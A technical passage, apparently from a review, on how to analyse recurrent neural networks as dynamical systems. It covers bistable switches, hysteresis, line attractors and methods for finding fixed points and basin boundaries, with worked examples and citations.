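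A simpler method is to train a classifier to predict the final attractor from the starting state, and to treat the region where its predictions are uncertain as the boundary. *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (2026) uses this method and describes two weaknesses. The classifier will smooth over fine detail or fractal structure in the true boundary, and if the training examples come mostly from one basin, the learned boundary will be in the wrong place.

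### How large a push a switch needs

Two networks can have the same number of attractors and still differ greatly in how easily they switch between them. Ceni and colleagues measure this with the *excitability threshold*, the distance from one attractor to the nearest state in another attractor's basin. An *excitable network attractor* is a set of attractors together with the transitions between them that a push of a given size can cause. It can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow for each transition.

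The threshold can differ between the two directions. For the single unit with w = 2, it is 1.915 both ways when I = 0. With a constant input of I = 0.5, the unit is still bistable, but it takes a push of only 0.43 to switch it up and 3.14 to switch it down. The upward threshold shrinks to zero as I approaches 0.533.

Ceni and colleagues built an example with two units. Each unit excites itself strongly enough to store one bit, and a weaker connection between the units favours states in which both store the same bit. In one setting, moving from a mismatched state to a matched one took a push of 0.49, and moving back took a push of 1.39. Strengthening the connection moved each mismatched state closer to its saddles, until both mismatched states vanished.

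Distance in state space is only part of the story, because an input pulse can move the state in only a few directions. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, *input-driven* threshold that counts only states the inputs can reach. It can never be smaller than the first. To estimate it in a trained network, they proceed as follows:

1. They record how each input pulse displaces the state when the network is near a given attractor.
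2. They find the few directions that account for most of these displacements, and lay a grid of states around the attractor in those directions.
3. They run the network from every grid point without input and note which attractor it reaches.
4. For each other attractor, they take the distance to the closest grid point that leads there.

They applied this to 500-unit networks that stored two bits. The four memories lay almost exactly in a plane, and the network's state stayed near that plane most of the time. But input pulses pushed the state out of the plane, and switching took place in a three-dimensional space around each attractor. Keeping only the two dimensions with the most activity would have shown the memories clearly but not how the network moved between them.

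The method also explained some mistakes. One network had two attractors beyond the four it needed, which its very low average error did not reveal. At about step 13,200 of a test run, it fell into one of the extra attractors and output about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the correct (−1, −1).

In another comparison, two networks performed almost equally well when there was little noise. The one whose graph contained two unwanted connections broke down when the standard deviation of the noise reached 0.08, while the other broke down at 0.14. Two networks are too few to establish a rule. The grid also had only 12 points along each edge, so it could easily have missed a thin piece of a basin, and Ceni and colleagues accept that basins too small for the grid to detect may exist.

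Fadera and Ashwin (2024), in *Arbitrary sensitive transitions in recurrent neural networks*, prove that a continuous-time network can realise a given graph of transitions with arbitrarily small positive thresholds, and they show how to choose the weights to do this. An earlier construction had to change the units' activation function, but theirs does not. Adjusting one weight shifts a curve up or down, which brings a stable and an unstable fixed point closer together, and the distance between them sets the threshold. They also show that the weights can be chosen to make erroneous transitions very rare.

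Their main theorem excludes graphs with arrows in both directions between the same two attractors, which an ordinary memory bit needs. Fadera and Ashwin extend the result to those graphs with bifurcation analysis and simulations. These networks were constructed to demonstrate the result, and training might never produce such sensitive switches. But the result implies that the number of attractors does not indicate how robust they are. A fixed-point search could find two attractors and a saddle in a network that a very small input would switch from one attractor to the other.

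### A noisy detector built around a switch

The switches so far respond to clear pulses. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, designed one that decides whether a fluctuating stimulus is strong enough to report. They chose its weights by calculation and did not train it. The weight matrix is the sum of a random part and a simple structured part:

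J_ij = (random weight) + m_i n_j / N

The structured part has *rank one*, which means that two lists of numbers, m and n, determine all its entries. The list n determines which patterns of activity the structured part picks up, and m is the pattern that it feeds back into the network. On average, unit i receives a total input of κm_i + I_i, where

κ = (1/N) Σ n_j φ_j

and φ_j is the average firing rate of unit j. The single number κ therefore summarises the structured activity of the whole network, much as x describes the single unit. The overlap between the two lists, Σ m_j n_j / N, plays the role of the self-weight w. When the overlap is large enough, above 1 if the random weights are weak, the network has two stable states with opposite values of κ. Strong random weights reduce κ or make the activity chaotic.

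To build the detector, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic aligned n with the stimulus and m with the output, and gave m and n enough overlap to make the network bistable at low stimulus strengths. The network starts each trial in the lower state. If the stimulus strength rises above a threshold, which they set at 0.5, the lower state disappears and κ jumps to the upper branch, just as the single unit jumps at I = 0.533.

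Because the stimulus fluctuates, the network can jump and give a response on one trial but stay in the lower state on another with the same average stimulus strength. When Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic plotted the probability of a response against the average strength, they got a smooth S-shaped curve, even though the response on each trial was all-or-none.

So the average response curve can be misleading about whether a second stable state exists. The unit with w = 0.9 responds steeply but has no second stable state, while this network has one that is not visible in the average. Recording single units would not have helped much either, because the bistability was not clearly visible in any of them. It appeared in the activity along m, a direction that an experimenter would have to know or discover.

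As the overlap approaches the value at which bistability begins, the network averages the stimulus over an increasingly long time, which reduces the effect of noise, but the threshold falls towards zero. At the chosen threshold of 0.5, the network averages over roughly the time constant of a single unit. An extra input can raise or lower the threshold without changing the weights. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this in a second task, in which a context signal determined whether a given stimulus could trigger the jump.

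### Hysteresis or lag

Testing for hysteresis seems to avoid these problems because it compares responses to the same input after different histories, but a system that merely responds slowly can show hysteresis too. Its output lags behind the input, so it is too low while the input rises and too high while the input falls.

Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*. They trained small recurrent vision networks to recognise still images of handwritten digits, with 21 steps for each image. They then made 45 sequences, one for each pair of digits, in which one digit changed into the other over 40 frames. They showed the networks each sequence forwards and then backwards, one frame per step.

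In all 45 sequences, the networks changed their answer at a different frame depending on the direction of the sequence. The average gap was 9.4 steps in networks with feedback within layers, 8.9 in networks with feedback from the higher layer to the lower one, and 5.9 in networks with both. Ernst and colleagues call about half of the transitions strictly bistable because the network's answers included only the two relevant digits on both passes, which is a different criterion from having two attractors under one input.

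They also report that a simple low-pass filter, which smooths its input and lags behind it, could not reproduce the curves. This rules out the most basic kind of lag, but not a nonlinear network with one stable state for each frame, because such a network can settle quickly in some regions and slowly in others.

The single unit shows how large the effect of lag can be. Suppose the input I moves steadily from −1 to +1 and back, with x settled before each sweep. The table gives the input at which x changes sign, with the plus sign for the upward sweep and the minus sign for the downward sweep.

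| Duration of each sweep | w = 2 (bistable) | w = 0.9 (one stable state) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 time constants | about ±0.83 | about ±0.20 |
| 400 time constants | about ±0.60 | about ±0.04 |
| Infinitely slow | ±0.533 | 0 |

In the fast sweep, the unit with one stable state changes sign about eight time constants later in one direction than in the other, a gap similar to the 5.9 to 9.4 steps in the vision networks. A gap of this size is therefore not evidence for a second stable state. The resemblance does not show that the vision networks lacked one, because a network step is not the same as a time constant of this unit.

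Slowing the sweep distinguishes the two cases. When the sweep takes ten times as long, the gap of the unit with w = 0.9 shrinks by about four-fifths, and it approaches zero as the sweep slows further. The gap of the bistable unit also shrinks, because part of it was lag, but it levels off at the distance between −0.533 and +0.533. Noise complicates the test because a slow sweep gives random fluctuations more time to push a bistable system over the boundary early, but the experimenter can usually switch noise off in an artificial network.

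Researchers who study human perception have long faced the same problem. Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, point out that people take time to decide and respond, so their reports would come late in both directions even if their perception had no hysteresis. One remedy is to change the stimulus so slowly that people respond to each step before the next one begins. Another is to stop each sequence at a different point and ask only afterwards whether the perception changed.

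Hock and Schöner describe the second method with an illusion in which pairs of flashing dots seem to move either vertically or horizontally, depending on the proportions of the rectangle they form. Each sequence began with proportions that strongly favoured one kind of motion and changed in steps towards proportions that favoured the other. When the height was 1.25 times the width, one participant still saw horizontal motion in every sequence that had started with horizontal motion, and vertical motion in most sequences that had started with vertical motion. Hock and Schöner attribute this persistence to neurons that excite one another once their activity is high enough, the same mechanism as in the single unit. Their method removes delays in reporting, but its results could still reflect a perception that was itself slow to change.

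With a recurrent vision network, the experimenter can also hold the last frame on until the network settles. For each frame in the middle of a sequence, one run would approach it from the first digit and another from the second. If lag caused the gap between the two runs, they would converge to the same state once the frame was held. If they stayed apart, a fixed-point search with that frame as the constant input should find an attractor at the end of each run, and bisection between the two attractors could then locate the boundary.

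## Line attractors and how to tell them from switches

A switch stores one bit. Once the single unit with w = 2 has settled in its upper state, its activity no longer shows whether the pulse that put it there was barely long enough or far longer than necessary. A network that weighs evidence must instead store a running total, which can take any value within a range.

A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points and can hold such a total. A *plane attractor*, a flat or curved sheet of fixed points, can hold two. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) use *continuous attractor* for any such continuum of fixed points that attracts nearby states. A small push away from the line dies out, but a push along it lasts because the state is now at a different fixed point (*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*,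 2023).

### How a zero eigenvalue adds up inputs

Close to a fixed point, a displacement δ from it changes at the rate Jδ + Bu(t), where J is the Jacobian and u(t) is the input. Each eigenvalue λ of J has two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector r is a pattern of displacement, and the left eigenvector ℓ is a list of weights that measures how much of that pattern a displacement contains. If the two are scaled so that ℓ·r = 1, the amount z = ℓ·δ follows an equation of its own:

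dz/dt = λz + ℓ·Bu(t)

With λ = 0 the first term disappears, and z is the sum of everything that has come in:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫ ℓ·Bu(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = t

If the eigenvalue λ is negative, the total leaks away and recent inputs count for more than old ones. If λ is positive, the contribution of early inputs grows until it dominates the total. A line attractor has λ = 0 because a small step along it leads to another fixed point, where the rate of change is still zero. A plane attractor has two zero eigenvalues.

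In discrete time the equation becomes z(t) = λz(t−1) + ℓ·J_inp u(t), and an input from k steps ago contributes in proportion to λᵏ. With λ = 1, all inputs contribute equally. For other values of λ, the time constant is again |1/ln|λ||, which is about 1,000 steps for λ = 0.999. A network that must remember something for 1,000 steps therefore needs an eigenvalue within about a thousandth of 1.

### A sheet of slow points

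Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two pulses it had received. The pulses lasted one second, had random values between −1 and 1, and came 5 to 30 seconds apart. The network had to remember both values separately, because the older one drops out of the average when the next pulse arrives. Someone designing such a network by hand might give it a plane attractor.

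The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of points that approximated a continuous attractor. Sussillo and Barak found it by accepting any point with q of at most 10⁻⁴. At each point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 belonged to patterns that decayed quickly. A much stricter search, with a tolerance of 10⁻²⁷, found only two fixed points, both with q of about 10⁻²¹. One attracted states from every direction along the sheet, and the other was a saddle. Sussillo and Barak accept that even these two may be ghosts rather than true fixed points.

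They then started the network from many of the slower points on the sheet and let it run undisturbed for 1,000 seconds. The state drifted slowly along the sheet, on paths shaped by the two fixed points. A normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much.

To check that the sheet explained the computation, the researchers replaced the network after each pulse with the linear approximation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The approximation stored the new value accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It was less accurate at moving the previous value into the place of the older one, with an error of 0.074.

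Sussillo and Barak also damaged the network by adding random noise to its recurrent weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 left the sheet in roughly the same place, but it raised q at all of the sheet's slow points and created a fixed point away from the sheet. The output drifted noticeably between pulses. The mean squared error rose from around 10⁻⁷ but stayed below 0.01 on average.

### Adding up one input and ignoring another

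Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a cloud of moving coloured dots, depending on a cue. Recordings showed that when motion was irrelevant, its signal still reached the prefrontal cortex, only somewhat weakened, but had almost no effect on the choice. To see how a circuit could receive a signal without that signal affecting the choice, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs and a context input, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial.

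The search for fixed points was run with the sensory inputs off and the context input on. In each of the two contexts, the fixed points lay approximately along a line. At each of these points, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the rest had strongly negative real parts. Each line had an ordinary attractor at either end, one corresponding to the output +1 and the other to −1. Evidence for one choice gradually moved the state towards the attractor for that choice.

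The network selects relevant inputs through the way its state relaxes back to the line after an input. Mante and colleagues found this by giving the network 1-millisecond pulses at each fixed point. Relevant and irrelevant pulses both initially moved the state along the line by a substantial amount, which ruled out the obvious explanation that relevant inputs push the state along the line and irrelevant ones push it sideways. As the state relaxed back to the line, the relaxation undid the movement from an irrelevant pulse and increased the movement from a relevant one.

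A system of two variables is enough to reproduce this. Let x₁ be the position along the line and x₂ the distance from it:

dx₁/dt = k x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Every state with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point. After a push of (a, b) from one of these points, x₂ decays from b to zero and moves x₁ by a further kb, so the final shift along the line is a + kb. A push of (1, 1) therefore shifts the state by 2 if k = 1 and by 0 if k = −1. The final shift is the dot product of the push with (1, k), the left eigenvector for λ = 0.

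Mante and colleagues call this left eigenvector the *selection vector*. In their network, it was parallel to the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one at every point along the line. The context input could change the selection vector by moving the network to a different line, where the Jacobian was different.

It is less certain that monkeys select inputs this way. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted models to recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms that explained the data equally well. In one, context changes the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it slightly changes the inputs. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that animals that perform equally well can use different solutions. That study starts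 from the hypothesis that evidence accumulates along a line attractor, so it mainly provides evidence about how the input is selected.

The line attractor depended on how Mante and colleagues trained the network. When they trained the same architecture only on strong evidence and without internal noise, it could answer accurately without adding up evidence for long. It developed a saddle between two attractors, with slow points only near the saddle. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) saw a similar effect of noise in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their networks, trained to answer several yes-or-no questions at once about two hidden quantities, developed a plane attractor with two near-zero eigenvalues at every fixed point, but a network trained without input noise did not.

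### Counting good and bad words

Line attractors also appear in networks trained on real text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that read a review one word at a time and classify it as positive or negative. Its main example was an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores) trained on Yelp reviews.

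They first started the network from states typical of its normal use and ran it without input. Its speed fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggested that it was usually close to a fixed point. They then minimised q, the squared change per step averaged over the units, from many such states and kept about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸. The points lay along a curve that ran in the same direction as the output weights.

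The slowest eigenvalue had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so by the end of a review of that length, the first word keeps about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction but only about 17% along the next two.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the left eigenvector to measure what each word added to the total. Neutral words added almost nothing, while positive and negative words had opposite effects. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, so these effects moved the state towards one end or the other. The network was therefore mostly counting good and bad words. They found the same arrangement in nearly all combinations of four architectures and three sets of reviews.

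The networks do more than count, since accuracy fell by about 4% when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each review. Words such as "not" and "extremely" change the network's response to the words that follow. They push the state off the line, and the state takes 5 to 10 steps to return.

### Why an exact line breaks

An exact line needs an eigenvalue of exactly zero at every point, and almost any change to the weights spoils this. Mathematicians call such a system *structurally unstable*. Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

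dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative values into zero. When w = 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative activity is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it. The stored value is the difference D = x₁ − x₂, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

For other values of w, the difference follows dD/dt = (w − 1)D while both units receive enough input to stay active, so a 1% change in w in either direction removes the line attractor. If w = 0.99, D shrinks with a time constant of 100 and the only fixed point is in the middle, so the memory fades. If w = 1.01, D grows with the same time constant until one unit silences the other. The system is then a switch, with attractors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a saddle between them.

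A ring attractor, a closed line suited to storing a direction, can break in more ways. Ságodi and colleagues randomly altered the weights of a six-unit model of the fly's sense of heading, which left it with between 2 and 12 fixed points, depending on the change. Stable points and saddles alternated around the ring. A ring can also lose all its fixed points, and the state then circles it slowly without stopping.

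This is a serious objection to continuous attractors as a theory of memory in the brain, where synapses change all the time. Ságodi and colleagues reply that the fixed points disappear but the line remains as a path. They rely on a theorem about systems whose continuous attractor is limited in extent and attracts nearby states at a definite rate. After a small, smooth change to such a system, a curve or surface of the same shape remains close to the original. States still move quickly towards this *slow manifold* and then slowly along it.

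They also show that the average memory error after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. In the two-unit system with w = 1.01, the highest speed is about 0.007, so after 10 units of time the average error is at most 0.07, on a line about 1.4 long. The actual average error is about 0.04. After 200 units the bound is as large as the line and is no longer useful.

Ságodi and colleagues tested the bound on networks trained to keep track of a heading for 256 steps, and the errors stayed within it over that period. When the networks ran for much longer, those with isolated fixed points drifted to the nearest stable one, and the error depended on how far apart the fixed points were. Networks that were equally accurate after 256 steps could therefore differ greatly later. The researchers added noise during training and excluded networks that performed poorly, so the results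 apply to good solutions found under those conditions.

### Tests that separate a line from a switch

The two-unit system is clearly a switch at w = 2, but it has the same arrangement of fixed points at w = 1.01, where it is a slightly imperfect line attractor. Counting fixed points therefore does not distinguish the two. The table shows what happens to a stored difference of D = 0.2.

| w | Fixed points | Eigenvalue along the line, near the middle | D after 10 units of time | D after 1,000 units |
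|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | one attractor | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1 | a continuous line | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.01 | two attractors and a saddle | +0.01 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 2 | two attractors and a saddle | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One test is to check how the points found by a search are spaced, and how that spacing changes with the tolerance. With w = 1.01, q stays below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ everywhere on the slow path between the two attractors. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁴, a search that starts on this path stops immediately, so the points will look like a continuous line because the starting states were spread out. A strict tolerance would gather them at the three fixed points. With w = 2, even the loose tolerance accepts only small regions around the three fixed points. The number of stable points also matters, because a line that has broken into 50 of them can still store a value quite finely.

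The size of the eigenvalues shows how fast the state leaves the middle of the line, but their sign matters too. If a slow path joins two attractors, the drift along it changes direction somewhere between them, and the eigenvalue along the path must indicate growth there. If the time constant is much longer than the trial, the network can use the path as a line during the trial.

A curve of slow points is not necessarily a line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained another version of their network to build up towards a decision even when the evidence was weak. This version had a curve of relatively slow points, but they did not count it as an approximate line attractor because the state drifted strongly along the curve to a single attractor.

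Long relaxation runs reveal this kind of drift directly. The analyst starts the network from many states it visits during the task, holds the input constant, and records the states after the length of a normal trial and again after a much longer time. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks through Diverse RNN Attractors*, used relaxation to compare networks that received the sensory input of an agent walking around a square arena. The states of a network trained mainly to report the agent's position settled onto a smooth sheet, where neighbouring points represented neighbouring positions. The states of a network trained mainly to remember which wall the agent had last touched settled at four separate points, one for each wall.

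The analyst can also push the state by different amounts and see whether the differences last. In the two-unit system, suppose a push raises D from 0.2 to 0.3. After 10 units of time, the pushed and unpushed runs still differ by 0.11 with w = 1.01, but with w = 2 they have both reached the same attractor. The push has to be in a suitable direction, because the relaxation can cancel its effect, as it did in the example with k = −1. It also has to start well away from the ends of the line, because a state pushed past the end comes back, which makes a line look like a switch.

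These tests can give different answers at different times. With w = 1.01, a state that starts at D = 0.2 takes about 160 units of time to come close to an attractor. The network is strictly bistable, but it has a graded memory throughout a task that lasts 10 units. If the task lasts 1,000 units, the network can store only one bit. A description of such a network should therefore give its time constant and the length of the task along with the number of attractors.

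The bistability at w = 1.01 is also very weak. Suppose the experimenter raises the constant input to one unit by c and lowers the input to the other by c. With w = 2, both attractors exist until c reaches about 0.33. With w = 1.01, one of them disappears when c is only about 0.005, so almost any steady evidence would remove the bistability.

The network of Mante and colleagues is hard to classify. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) revisits the task and finds that, with the sensory inputs off, the supposed line attractor is a slow curve along which states gradually approach a stable fixed point. With the inputs held on, the network has two stable fixed points and an unstable one. It can therefore look like a line attractor or a switch depending on the input, so the analyst has to repeat the tests with the input off and with it held at values that occur in the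 task.

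## What a fixed-point search can miss

The direct test for bistability requires only two starting states that settle in different places under the same constant input. Showing that a network has only one stable state is much harder, because a search from sampled starting points cannot rule out others.

Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches on their three-bit memory network. If one starting point in 1,000 led to another stable state, the chance that 600 independent starts would all miss it is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. After 600 misses, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.5% of starts drawn in the same way lead to such a state.

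The starting points usually come from states the network visits during its task, so they may all be far from a stable state that the network enters only after an unusual input. Yamaguti and Nakamura used six starting points for each rhythm: the average state and five copies of it with small random changes. This is reasonable for finding a fixed point near the rhythm, but it reveals little about the rest of the state space.

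Stubenrauch and Keup (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network. They found that the fixed points and the states the network visits occupy separate shells, so every search from a visited state starts some distance from any fixed point.

A theorem from topology can sometimes show that a list of fixed points is incomplete. In a rate network whose firing rates level off, the leak outweighs the feedback when activity is very high, so all distant states flow inwards. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions (including none) and −1 if it has an odd number. If no Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, these values must sum to +1 over all fixed points. The 26 points of the three-bit memory give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so the search missed at least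 seven fixed points if the counts of unstable directions are right. This doesn't undermine the explanation of how the network switches, which Sussillo and Barak tested separately.

The theorem doesn't help in the case that matters most here. If a search misses both a stable state and a saddle, their contributions of +1 and −1 cancel, so the total is still correct.

### Proving that there is no other state

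For some networks, a simple proof rules out a second fixed point. Let s be the largest factor by which the weight matrix J can stretch a vector. If x and y are both fixed points under the same input, then x − y = J(r(x) − r(y)). The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the right-hand side is at most s times as long as x − y. If s is below 1, this is possible only when x = y. The same condition makes any two runs with the same input converge to each other, which also rules out a second attractor of any other kind. But most networks with a useful memory have an s of 1 or more, so the test is inconclusive for them.

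Another approach is interval analysis, which de Almeida Ayres and de Figueiredo use to find all the fixed points of a map. The computer calculates bounds on the rate of change over a whole region at once. Take the single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x). For x between 0.5 and 0.75, −x is at least −0.75 and 2 tanh(x) is at least 0.92, so the rate is positive and the interval contains no fixed point. If the bounds include zero, the computer splits the region and tries again. This gives a proof, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of units. Cutting each axis into only four pieces divides the state space of a 64-unit network into about 3 × 10³⁸ regions.

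Networks of ReLU units are easier to handle. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so the network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. The analyst can assume a pattern of active units, solve the resulting linear equations for a fixed point, and check whether the solution has that pattern.

The two mutually inhibiting units of the previous section show how this works. Their equations contain the brackets [1 − w x₂]₊ and [1 − w x₁]₊, so there are four patterns to check:

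| Brackets assumed positive | Solution (x₁, x₂) | w = 2 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | both equal 1/(1 + w) | fixed point | fixed point |
| First only | (1, 0) | fixed point | contradiction |
| Second only | (0, 1) | fixed point | contradiction |
| Neither | (0, 0) | contradiction | contradiction |

With w = 0.99, for example, the solution (1, 0) makes the second bracket 0.01, which contradicts the assumption that it is not positive. The table proves that the system has exactly three fixed points at w = 2 and one at w = 0.99.

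A network of M units has 2ᴹ patterns, far too many to check for most networks. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, therefore developed a search algorithm called SCYFI:

1. Choose a pattern of active units at random.
2. Solve the linear equations for that pattern.
3. If the solution has the assumed pattern, record it as a fixed point.
4. If not, use the solution's own pattern as the next guess. After a set number of failures, start again from a new random pattern.

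In the example with w = 2, starting from "neither" gives (0, 0), where both brackets are positive. The next guess is therefore "both", which leads directly to the saddle.

SCYFI needs no tolerance, because each point it accepts is an exact solution. It can also find cycles of k steps by working with k patterns at a time. In tests on networks with one planted fixed point, the number of patterns it had to try usually grew no faster than a polynomial in the number of units. With enough restarts it almost certainly finds everything, but Eisenmann and colleagues could not say in general how many are enough, so a finished run does not prove that nothing was missed.

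Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, do give such a proof for ReLU-type networks with low-rank weights. If the weight matrix has rank R, the fixed points for a given input all lie in an R-dimensional space. Each unit's threshold divides this space with a flat boundary, and N boundaries create at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

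regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. For 100 units and rank 2 this is 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ patterns in total. The analyst can solve all 5,051 sets of equations and be sure of having every fixed point. At rank 5 the number rises to about 79 million, and at rank 10 to about 19 trillion.

Pals and colleagues compared the two methods on a network with 17 fixed points. When SCYFI solved as many sets of equations as the exhaustive method, it generally missed some of the fixed points. The exhaustive method is not always faster. It also finds only fixed points, so a network where it finds a single stable fixed point could still have a second attractor that is a cycle.

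Both methods require piecewise-linear units. An analyst could replace each tanh curve with a few straight segments, or reduce a full weight matrix to low rank, but the proof would then apply only to the simplified network.

### Following a curve from one fixed point to the next

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, take a different approach, which also works for smooth networks. The analyst chooses a direction c and looks for all states whose velocity is a multiple of it:

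F(x) = αc

This gives N equations for N + 1 unknowns, the N activations and α, so the solutions normally form a curve called the *directional fiber*. Every fixed point lies on it, because zero velocity is a multiple of any direction. The computer follows the curve in small steps and records each place where α passes through zero.

The two-variable system used earlier, with attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin, is an example. If c points along x₁, the second rate, x₁/2 − x₂, must be zero on the fiber, so the fiber is the straight line x₂ = x₁/2. A search that follows this line from one attractor reaches the saddle and then the other attractor.

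A fiber can also consist of several separate pieces. With c = (−0.19, 1), the equation becomes

x₂(0.81 − x₁²) = −0.095 x₁

which has no solution at x₁ = 0.9 or x₁ = −0.9. The fiber breaks into three pieces with one fixed point on each, and following any one of them reveals nothing about the other two. The method therefore guarantees that all fixed points are on the fiber, but not that the computer will reach them. Trying several directions helps, although it doesn't amount to a proof.

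### Searching for the boundary

Methods that locate the separatrix show how far each attractor's basin extends, but they need something to start from. Dabholkar and Barak train their function ψ around boundary points found by bisecting between two known attractors, so an analyst who knows of only one attractor cannot find those points this way. Dabholkar and Barak also do not guarantee that a small error in ψ means a small error in the position of the boundary.

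*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* starts from saddles instead. Close to a saddle, the stable eigenvectors give the boundary exactly. The algorithm samples points on this piece of the boundary, runs the network backwards until the points enter neighbouring linear regions, and fits a flat or curved piece there, repeating this until it has the whole surface. In a 15-variable network trained to choose between two options, the two stable states lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to disturb than the other.

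In the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional ReLU unit. Every network state must also have exactly one possible previous state, a property the researchers encouraged with an extra penalty during training. An assessor cannot apply that penalty to a finished network without changing the network. If the earlier search missed a saddle, the method also misses that saddle's boundary.

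A saddle can still help to find other attractors when only one is known. The analyst can push the state slightly to each side of the saddle along an unstable direction and run the network forwards. If one of these runs settles somewhere new, it has reached an attractor that the search missed.

### Slow points, cycles and changing inputs

A loose tolerance can cause the opposite error, where the search counts a slow point as a second stable state. Kantorovich's theorem provides a stricter test than a threshold on q. Newton's method estimates the displacement from a candidate to the true fixed point as −J⁻¹F, where J is the Jacobian. Let η be the length of this step, β the largest factor by which J⁻¹ can stretch a vector, and L a bound on how quickly the Jacobian changes with the state. If βηL is at most ½, there is a true fixed point nearby. For the single unit with w = 2, the candidate x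 = 1.9 passes because the product is about 1.21 × 0.015 × 1.54 = 0.03. A ghost fails because the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue of zero, so J⁻¹ does not exist.

A network can also be bistable with only one stable fixed point, or with none. Dabholkar and Barak built an example that rotates steadily while its radius follows

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³

The state ends up circling at radius 1 or radius 3, depending on where it starts, and there is no fixed point. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* describes a more realistic case, a 25-variable network trained on the voltage of a cortical neuron. It has a stable fixed point, which corresponds to rest, and a stable 38-step cycle, which corresponds to regular spiking. A search limited to fixed points would find only one stable state and miss the bistability.

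SCYFI can find such cycles, but only up to a maximum length that the analyst sets. Chaotic attractors contain no stable points or cycles. A sensible safeguard is to run the network forwards for a long time from many states and check that every run ends at an attractor on the list. This can still miss attractors with small basins. ChaosBook notes that running forwards reveals an attracting cycle if its basin is reasonably large.

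A changing input can make a network bistable even if the network has only one stable state when the input is held at any of the values it takes. The single unit with w = 2 has one stable state at a constant input of 0.6 and one at −0.6. If the input alternates between these values every time constant, neither phase lasts long enough to switch the unit, which takes about 11.8 time constants at 0.6. The unit keeps fluctuating around high or low activity, depending on where it started. A fixed-point search at each of the two inputs would miss this bistability. To find it, the analyst has to include the input's timing in the system, for example by searching for fixed points of the map that advances the unit by one full input period.

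### Leaving a variable out of the state

All these methods assume that the analyst has identified the whole state. Consider two units that excite each other:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(y)
dy/dt = −y + 2 tanh(x)

This system is bistable, with stable states at (1.915, 1.915) and (−1.915, −1.915). An analyst who studies only x and treats y as a constant input will find exactly one stable state for each value of y and conclude that there is no switch.

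Leaving out a variable can also create a false switch. Suppose a unit tires as it remains active, and a stands for its fatigue:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) − a
da/dt = (1.5x − a)/T

With a held at zero, x has stable states at ±1.915. In the full system, a fixed point requires a = 1.5x, so 2.5x = 2 tanh(x), which is true only at x = 0. That point is unstable for any T above 1, and the unit alternates between high and low activity indefinitely.

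In an AI system, the state includes everything the model carries from one step to the next. For an LSTM, that means the gated memory cells as well as the outputs. For the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model from 2025, it includes the stored history from which each unit computes its activity.

### Large responses from a single stable state

Eigenvalues describe what happens to a disturbance in the long run, but it may grow a great deal first. This can happen when the Jacobian is *non-normal*, meaning that JJᵀ and JᵀJ differ and the eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. The simplest example is

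dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

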